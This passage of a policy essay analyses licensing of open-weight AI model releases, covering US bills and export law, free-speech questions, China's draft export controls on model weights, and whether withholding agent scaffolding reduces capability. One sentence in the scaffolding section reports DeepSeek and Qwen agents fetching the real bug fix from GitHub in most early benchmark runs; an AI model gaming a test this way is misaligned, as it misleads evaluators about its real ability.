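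Both proposals would stop other federal officials from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk, and both would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's limit on federal officials applies only where imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the action. An administration that gave another reason, such as foreign military use, could still try export controls.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require leading companies to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models. A company can shut down or slow a model on its own servers, but it can't control other people's copies. Unless the law made an exception for published weights, it could effectively ban publishing them.

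### Why export law does not cover published weights

The government already licenses exports of sensitive technology. The main obstacle to treating the publication of weights as such an export is section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7* reproduces. Under that section, unclassified technology or software that is made available to the public without limits on further distribution, such as by posting it on a public website, counts as "published" and falls outside the rules.

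This is awkward for a licensing authority, because a developer can take weights outside the rules by publishing them, which is the act the authority wants to control. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the exclusion depended on the terms of each model's licence. A developer that forbids users to pass the weights on, or gives them only to approved researchers, might therefore lose the exclusion, even though such releases are easier to control than unrestricted ones.

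Regulators could write an exception for weights. The same section already has two exceptions, one for some published encryption software and one for files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun or its frame. The second is the closer precedent because it covers only ready-to-use files, not general writing about guns. An exception for weights could likewise cover the weights of models above a threshold for dangerous capability, but not papers about those models.

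An American exception would not affect weights that a Chinese company had already posted. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the best chokepoint is the developer, before it uploads the files. Foreign models require other chokepoints, such as the supply of advanced chips.

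Removing the exclusion would also invite a constitutional challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The essay also questions whether answering a foreign user's prompts counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. If it does not, export law is best suited to private transfers of weights to foreign recipients, because it fits hosted access poorly and excludes open publication.

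### Whether weights are speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something before any court has found it unlawful. A release licence would be a prior restraint if model weights are speech, but it is not settled whether they are.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and according to Lawfare, a district court held that the source code, like the paper, was speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

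Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads weights this way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law against transferring dangerous weights regulates what they do. Courts have upheld restrictions of this kind even for source code.

Another essay in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion, treating language models as pure speech because they model human expression. On this view, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a biological attack would surely count as a compelling interest, but the government would find it harder to prove that a particular model raised the risk enough and that a narrower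 measure would not work.

The argument from function is stronger when a government objects to a dangerous capability than when it objects to what a model says, for example about politics or history. A program that finds and exploits software flaws does the same damage whatever ideas went into its training. A licence law limited to measured abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, would therefore be easier to defend than one that let officials refuse "harmful" models in general.

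Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. This is prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole scheme after years of work. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove its case there. A licence for weights would also need clear standards, so that officials could not refuse a model because they disliked its developer.

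The FRONTIER Act meets some of these requirements by setting short deadlines, requiring written reasons and putting the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing. But apart from constitutional claims, a developer can't get a court to review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. Even then, the judge asks only whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that usually favours the government. Anthropic's draft is closer to *Freedman* because Commerce has to go to court first. That also makes it slower against a developer that is ready to upload, so Congress may have to choose between the design that is more likely to survive a court challenge and the one that stops a release faster.

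### The dispute over licensing

The best argument for a licence is that a developer gets most of the benefit of publishing its model, while other people bear much of the risk. A licence also holds careful and careless developers to the same standard and lets officials use intelligence about attackers that no company has. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has urged Congress to make the executive order's protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

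A statute could also be fairer to developers than the present arrangements, under which a company may be left waiting for a letter from the Commerce Department. A statute could tell the company the test, the deadline and how to go to court. The Institute for Law & AI praised an earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a serious attempt to deal with national security risks in a transparent and democratically legitimate way.

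Opponents doubt that a licence would control the capability. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider stops people from getting an ability or only decides who gets it easily. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and the developers who adapt them have spread innovation around the world. These objections are strong for models about as good as foreign ones already available, but much weaker for an American model well ahead of every open rival, because refusing it a licence could delay attackers by months.

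Critics also see a risk of regulatory capture. Anthropic sells hosted access and keeps its weights private, so a release licence would have almost no effect on it but could burden competitors that give their models away. The News International points out that a company the law would regulate wrote the draft bill.

A rule that benefits its author can still be a good rule, so it is better to judge the system by who would run it. By that standard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal deserves more suspicion. The Straits Times reports that he wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves, and that AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. If closed developers dominated such a body, they could vote on whether a competitor may publish its weights. A public authority without industry votes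 would avoid this, though it would still depend on the laboratories for much of its expertise.

The charge of secrecy has more evidence behind it. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the June order against Anthropic came in a letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports. Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could game a public test and its questions might help attackers, but this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the legal standard or the reasons for a refusal. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce publish final orders, with redactions, but provisional orders would go only to the developer and Congress.

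In a July 2026 letter quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that cutting off models available abroad would "entrench incumbents" and raise startups' costs. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey said that open-weight models powered their products. The letter opposed restrictions on foreign models, but a slow licence for American ones would also leave startups with fewer models to choose from.

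A high threshold exempts most of these companies from applying, since few startups train models with 10²⁶ operations. Startups that fine-tune a very large published model may be an exception. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training together with later modifications, and does not make fully clear whether such a startup becomes a frontier developer itself. Congress could clarify this by counting only the compute that each company itself uses.

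A small developer that does train a powerful model will find it harder to avoid the cost of producing evidence. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. A company with one model and little revenue may be unable to pay for a comparable test, but the authority could run it at public expense. Lowering the standard for small companies would be a mistake, because their weights also cannot be recalled once released.

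The Atlantic Council would prefer regulators to pursue "conduct, not code", and the executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution punishes people who misuse open models without restricting the models themselves. It can deter criminals who expect to be caught, but it does little against a foreign intelligence service, or when an attack is so large that punishing the attacker afterwards would be too late.

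## China's draft export licence for model weights

China has drafted a kind of export licence that the United States lacks. Chinese developers would need it before sending the weights of a very powerful model abroad, which would include publishing them for anyone to download.

The first signs came in July 2026. The Standard's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described a month of meetings about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. They discussed both closed and open-weight models, though two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might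 use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also considering controls on training data and on manufacturing Chinese-designed chips abroad.

On 17 July President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports. But on 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that China has revised this list regularly since 2001. In recent years it has mostly used the list for fields where it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing.

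The public could comment until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. A temporary duty to register exports has applied since October.

### What China would ban and what it would license

China would ban the export of six of the 23 AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the main entries.

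| Field | Export banned | Export licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of frontier models |
| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection | AI that helps find vulnerabilities |
| Agents | High-performance agents for settings such as defence | Some methods for planning, tool use and cooperation between agents |
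| Detecting fakes | Certain systems for checking data that crosses China's border | Other highly accurate detectors |
| Speech and language | None | Voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Hardware | None | Some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |

Core data is information whose leak could do especially serious damage to political security, the economy or public order. Important data is one level below. A model trained on either can fall under the rules even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer takes certain precautions, such as making sure the model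 does not reproduce the data. It also exempts important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Officials would have to rely on the developer's records to check any of this.

The ban on malicious-code AI could matter most for safety, but its scope is unclear. The draft sets technical thresholds and refers to attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. A general-purpose model could reach such thresholds without being designed for attacks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think classification may depend partly on whether a system is specifically or mainly intended for sensitive uses. If officials judged models by ability alone, a Chinese company might be unable to publish an open model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview. The company could publish the same model with an ordinary frontier licence, or with none, if officials judged it by purpose instead.

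### Three tests for a frontier model

The licence for frontier models covers their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, as well as methods for training them or running them faster. A model counts as a frontier model if it meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models it would catch | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released by 20 October 2026 | Train for less time, or distil a stronger model |
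| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Build a slightly smaller model |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking, but probably Kimi K3 in July and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October | Publish before anyone has ranked the model, or after it has dropped out |

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they favour sparse models, which are more likely to exceed the size threshold. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed that size.

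The compute test may soon matter too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A 10-trillion-parameter model as sparse as Kimi K3 would use about 370 billion parameters for each token and reach 10²⁶ operations after about 45 trillion training tokens.

A developer can get below the size threshold by changing the model's design. If nearly all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are in its 896 experts, a version with 630 experts would have just under 2 trillion. It could still use 16 experts at a time, so the computation for each token would hardly change. The smaller version would probably know somewhat less, but it would still be strong and would need no licence under this test.

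The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide requests, safety, training efficiency or some other measure, and the draft does not name the rankings that count. A model could therefore need a licence because it is unusually safe. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led the usage chart of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese state media often cite that chart, so officials might well accept it as a qualifying ranking.

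A model's rank also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-July. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best Chinese model with 47 points; the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. Part of the drop is due to a change in Artificial Analysis's method between the two dates.

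According to Akin, whether a model needs a licence depends on its rank at the time of export. Read literally, this would reward a developer for publishing the weights on launch day, before anyone had tested or ranked the model. If the developer offered hosted access first, the model could enter the top ten in the meantime and then need a licence. A rule meant to slow risky releases should not give developers a reason to skip hosted access. The final text could fix this by letting the ministry test unranked models itself.

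### Three routes out of China

Suppose a Chinese company has an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters and a bank in Brazil wants to use it. The rules the company faces depend on how the bank gets access to the model.

If the model stays on servers in China and the bank uses it through an API, app or website, the company needs no licence. The Ministry of Commerce explained in its published answers to reporters (October 2026) that the requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, which does not happen with hosted access. The United States took the opposite approach in June, when it used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's hosted models. The ministry would also exempt "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, but has not defined the term. Colville suggests it may mean compressed models on laptops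 or small office servers.

If the company puts the weights on a server outside China, it is exporting technology, even if it owns the server and gives no one else a copy. It could get what the ministry calls an automatic licence, because the risk is easier to control on the company's own machines. If it gives the weights to the bank, or to an American cloud company that serves the bank, it would probably need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports Colville's warning that this could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

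The last route is to publish the weights. This would also count as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence and describes the process as export upon filing. The rules would not apply to technology that is already public, through open release or an academic paper, so the draft would not cover the published weights of Kimi K3, although the model is well above the size threshold. ChinaTalk notes that this exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

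The company would therefore have more trouble giving the weights to one bank than publishing them for everyone, after which the bank and the cloud company could download them anyway. This makes little sense as protection against misuse, since a bank is easier to monitor than the public. It makes more sense if the government mainly wants to stop private deals that move Chinese technology to a foreign competitor, while leaving open release alone.

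American export law has a similar exclusion, but a Chinese developer, unlike an American one, would need the automatic licence before publishing. This would at least give the government advance notice of the release.

How far in advance a developer would have to apply depends on what "automatic" means. China has no procedure for automatic technology licences. It has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, mainly to monitor trade, and Colville reports that these usually take ten working days. If the same wait had applied to Kimi K3 and Moonshot AI had applied on launch day, it could have published the weights on 30 July instead of 27 July. The three-day delay would have made little difference to users or to defenders who wanted time to patch their software.

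### The registration duty

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty also covers exports already under way on that date, and it will last until the revised list takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with a temporary duty like this.

An exporter has to register when it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
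- licenses someone abroad to use it;
- passes ownership or control of the technology to a foreign party;
- does anything else the ministry later specifies.

The point about ownership and control would have covered Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo the purchase after an investment review. ChinaTalk expects that a similar sale would need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company had moved its headquarters out of China.

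The list does not name open publication, which has no particular recipient and often no contract beyond the download terms. But those terms do license people abroad to use the weights, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open release. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them, so a cautious company will register.

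At least two companies have registered. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account did not name the technologies. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer might need a licence under the draft even though it is not a model, because it speeds up one that tops a usage chart. State media had good reason to report that registration was easy, but both companies did complete it within a week of the announcement.

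The registration form covers who will receive the technology, what it is for and how secret it is. Registration is not a safety review, and ChinaTalk's account of the form mentions no test of what a model could help an attacker do.

### Why Beijing had allowed open releases

Two months before the draft, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) asked why the Chinese government had let companies publish models as strong as Kimi K3 when it could easily have stopped them. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, began by saying that open models brought Chinese companies attention, investors and talent, and challenged the high prices of American rivals. Open models also let other companies supply the computing power that Chinese start-ups lacked.

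Webster doubts that the Communist Party will restrict open models for fear that dissidents will use them, although outsiders often expect it to. A dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach the public through China's main online platforms, which require users to verify their identity and which the state watches closely.

Webster takes the risk of cyberattacks on China more seriously, but argues that it had not yet outweighed the benefits. China was already vulnerable to the United States, which has strong models. Other attackers would need skill and computing power as well as the weights. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos could change this assessment, particularly if people blamed it for a disaster, as many blamed China for Covid. A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might do the same, although Beijing could respond by requiring developers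 to filter training data instead of banning open release.

Webster's last reason is that China was behind. If its open models trail the American frontier by about six months, the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first, and Beijing will have time to block the next release. This strategy is reasonable only if the Americans notice the danger and disclose it within those months. A licence requirement already in force would let officials act in time, so the October draft is a natural next step for a government that thinks as Webster describes.

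Webster also warned against reading Xi's July speech as unconditional support for open weights, since Xi had called in the same speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. In its October answers, the ministry likewise promised both to support open source and to keep AI under human control.

### Record-keeping, a lever or a way to sell access

Colville and ChinaTalk both think the immediate purpose is to gather information. Colville thinks the priority is to monitor exports, not to obstruct them. ChinaTalk suggests that the ministry is using registration to learn what companies send abroad before it decides what to license. The automatic licence and the quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax support this reading.

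Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a warning that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. Colville agrees that the ministries have gained the power to delay, block or redirect future releases, and gives rare earths as a precedent. In 2025 China required ordinary licences for rare earth exports and processed them slowly, which was enough to cripple supply abroad without a ban. An automatic licence should leave less room for delay, but officials could remove a category of models from the automatic track without writing a new law.

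This reading is weaker if Webster is right that Beijing could already stop any release by legal or informal means, because a licence would then add less than it seems to. It would still give officials advance notice and a public legal basis for refusal, which would be easier to defend to trading partners than a private phone call.

Others believe that China wants to keep its technology at home and charge foreigners for using it. The exemption for hosted access fits this view, because it favours a way of earning money that keeps the weights in China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent and that "the monetization phase has begun". Alibaba's request for a share of the revenue when other companies host Qwen3.8-Max is a sign of this, though a company can want revenue without instruction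 from the state.

But the draft makes open publication easy, which a government that mainly wanted to sell access would not do. China's shortage of chips would also limit how many foreign customers its companies could serve from their own machines. Record-keeping best explains the current draft. Whatever the ministries intended, the licence would give them a way to restrict access, and they would be most likely to use it after a serious attack involving a Chinese model or during a trade dispute.

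### Countries that build on Chinese weights

Foreign governments have to plan for that possibility. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Chilukuri also helped to compile a CNAS index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by another of the index's compilers, counts 50 language models among them. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish, in China or elsewhere.

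Some of these national projects are built on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives both examples. It also describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, and warns that an institution that distributes models can also restrict access to them. China's Ministry of Commerce has already promised the organisation's members easier terms for some technology exports.

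If China stopped open releases tomorrow, Rakuten and Singapore would keep their present models, because the weights are already on their machines, but they would not get the next version. A national model that can't move to a newer base falls further behind with each generation, so its owners would have to find another open model, train their own or rent access. Renting from a Chinese company would be the simplest option under the draft, since hosted access needs no licence. But it would send their users' prompts to a foreign provider, which many of these governments chose open weights to avoid.

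## Publishing weights while withholding the agent software

A developer can also publish a model's weights but withhold its scaffolding, the software that lets the model work as an agent. Anyone can still download the model and ask it questions, but they would need to find or write other software before it could carry out a long task. The policy is based on the assumption that most people who have only the weights will end up with a weaker system than the developer's. Whether they do depends on how good the free alternatives are and how much of an agent's skill comes from the scaffolding.

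### What scaffolding does

A model on its own only turns text into more text. Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. A programmer with only the model may well fix the bug with its help, but has to guess which file contains the fault, paste it into the prompt, copy the suggested correction back into the program, run the tests and paste in any error message.

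Scaffolding automates that work in a loop:

1. The scaffolding sends the model the bug report, some general instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model outputs a request, such as a search for the word "discount" in every file.
3. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model outputs further requests, to open a file, change two lines and run the tests. The scaffolding carries out each one and returns the result.
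5. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the model tries another correction. When it outputs an answer without requesting a tool, the loop ends.

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) studied the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Rombaut sorts their parts into three layers: control of the loop, tools and environment, and management of resources such as memory.

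The choice of tools differs widely. mini-SWE-agent, a free program that its makers describe as a 100-line agent, gives the model only a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent, according to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

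The scaffolding sends all of this to the model again at every step, along with the conversation so far, and fixing a hard bug can take more than 100 steps. A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the older parts of a long conversation, while mini-SWE-agent stops when it reaches the limit. Scaffolding can also keep a memory outside the conversation. Claude Code keeps short pointers loaded at all times and fetches detailed project notes when it needs them, according to AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source*.

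Some scaffolding coordinates several copies of a model. METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, uses a program called Triframe in its tests. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

The last part is a sandbox, a protected environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage. OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on the operating system for this, while Claude Code relies more on layers of review, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). Even a harmless task needs some limits. Liu and Han found that in early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts.

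### Whether a developer's own scaffolding is better

A fair test of the policy compares the scaffolding a developer would withhold with the best scaffolding anyone can download. Comparing the withheld scaffolding with the bare model would exaggerate the policy's effect, because few people who want an agent would use the model without scaffolding.

Liu and Han ran seven models with three agent programs, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs in which an agent's fix must pass the project's tests. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed 13 per cent of outcomes. Switching the agent program also changed 13 per cent, while switching the model changed 26 per cent. None of the three programs was consistently best.

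The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are the most relevant, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1 per cent, mini-SWE-agent 93.1 per cent and OpenCode 93.4 per cent. If Anthropic published the weights of Opus 5.5 but withheld Claude Code, people using free scaffolding would probably lose about two percentage points on ordinary bugs. DeepSeek's own scaffolding had no visible advantage on the hardest tasks either. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 21 of the 45, while the other three programs solved between 19 and 23.

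Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a gap of 13 points only about half the time. With the larger set, they could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 longer programming tasks, including 51 selected as especially hard. Each model used three publicly available agent programs, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi.

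| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, all tasks | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| GLM-5.3, hard tasks | 43 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 44 of 51 |
| Kimi K3, all tasks | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K3, hard tasks | 45 of 51 | 41 of 51 | 45 of 51 |
| Inkling, all tasks | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Inkling, hard tasks | 29 of 51 | 21 of 51 | 32 of 51 |

The differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are small partly because the test is too easy, since a model that solves 96 per cent of tasks has little room to improve. But GLM-5.3's results barely change even on the hard tasks, which leave more room. Inkling, the weakest of the three, depends much more on its scaffolding. Its best result came from a free program, though, so withholding private software would not have prevented it.

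METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose programs by estimating time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat a plain loop called ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples, no better than chance. Codex with GPT-5 beat Triframe, another of METR's programs, in only 14.5 per cent. METR notes that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests ran unattended. With minor changes, the products might have done moderately better.

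Other comparisons have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that xAI's own scaffolding raised Grok 4's score on SWE-bench Verified by 14 to 16 points over the public SWE-agent. This is the best evidence for the policy because it compares a developer's own software with a free program. It doesn't show how Grok 4 would have scored with other free scaffolding, and the paper notes that such comparisons don't isolate which component makes the difference.

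*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test in which one model's success rate ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across eight agent programs. The test had only 25 tasks, so the range is a difference of five tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a customer-service test with only 15 tasks. Changing the scaffolding moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks (0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1), but chance alone could account for a difference of about two.

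A poor connection between the scaffolding and a test can also greatly affect scores. Liu and Han describe a comparison in which one program scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Someone who downloads weights and sets up the scaffolding badly could see a similar drop in performance, but only until they fix the setup or someone else publishes working instructions.

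Nearly all this evidence comes from programming, and good scaffolding might matter more for hacking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three open-source programs and included six security tasks. Each program succeeded in only one or two of its 12 attempts at these tasks, so the results are little help in comparing the programs. A developer with a much better system for planning an attack and delegating parts of it would have more reason to withhold it than one with an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not include such a system.

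### How quickly outsiders rebuild it

Most people would not need to rebuild the withheld agent software. Zaninotto examined 246 open-source repositories that contain scaffolding or are labelled as scaffolding in their own descriptions. OpenCode can connect to more than 75 providers and to models on the user's own machine, according to AI Central's *Escape Velocity*. The developers of Cline, another open program, reported that its use, measured in tokens, grew twentyfold in four months as open-weight models spread to more kinds of office work (Faye, 2026, *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth*).

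Withholding scaffolding is therefore unlikely to stop even the opportunists whom a restriction on weights would deter. Installing free scaffolding is much easier than finding the hardware for a large model, so anyone who can run the weights can probably install the scaffolding too.

Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source code public on 31 March 2026 by including a debugging file in version 2.1.88 that led to the full source, about 512,000 lines. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, and developers copied the code across GitHub within hours (VentureBeat, 2026). Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

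A South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rebuild the core design in another programming language, Python, and published the result before sunrise (Shrivastava, *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*). The project received 50,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in two hours, according to Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků*. Developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, published detailed analyses of how Claude Code coordinates its agents, AI Central reports.

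Jin had the leaked code to work from, so the speed of the rebuild does not show how long it would take to develop Claude Code independently. Stars measure popularity, not whether the copy worked as well as the original. The test scores are better evidence, because OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent came close to Claude Code's results, though neither is a copy of it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* points out that the leak did not include Claude's weights. People who had the code still needed a model. Under the policy considered here, the weights would already be public, so a leak of the agent software would end the restriction at once.

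Ordinary sales of the agent software could also end the withholding. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, and some developers use it with cheaper models from other companies, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*. A developer that published its weights and sold similar scaffolding would therefore be supplying both parts of the system. To keep the scaffolding from people who have the weights, it would have to run the software on its own servers or not sell it.

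### How agent skill moved into the weights

Scaffolding used to matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2024 model GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent of tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8 per cent with Agentless, which leads a model through a fixed series of steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares these scores with a range of 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of that smaller range may come from the difference between the two Opus models. With GPT-4o, someone who had only SWE-agent because Agentless was withheld would have solved two-fifths fewer tasks.

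The change came from training. Developers now give models many tasks to carry out with tools, and adjust the weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. The model learns to search before editing, to run the tests and to try something else after an error. Earlier scaffolding had to impose this behaviour, but the scaffolding for a newer model can be little more than software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results.

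Liu and Han found direct signs of this in Claude Code. They separately removed its file-editing tools, removed its command line, and went back to a version from a year earlier. With each change, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest bugs. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffolding program, over which token use nearly doubled but a fixed model's score did not significantly improve.

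Dan and colleagues found that models keep their working habits when the agent software changes, so a user who downloads the weights gets those habits too. Inkling spent 42 to 51 per cent of its time reading and searching, whichever agent software it used. GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58 per cent of its time testing and building software. For all three models studied, testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success.

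Smaller models benefit more from agent software. Liu and Han cite a study in which better handling of long conversations nearly doubled a small model's score when the model was limited to 20,000 tokens at a time. Withholding agent software would therefore most affect the models least worth restricting.

### Withholding the agent training

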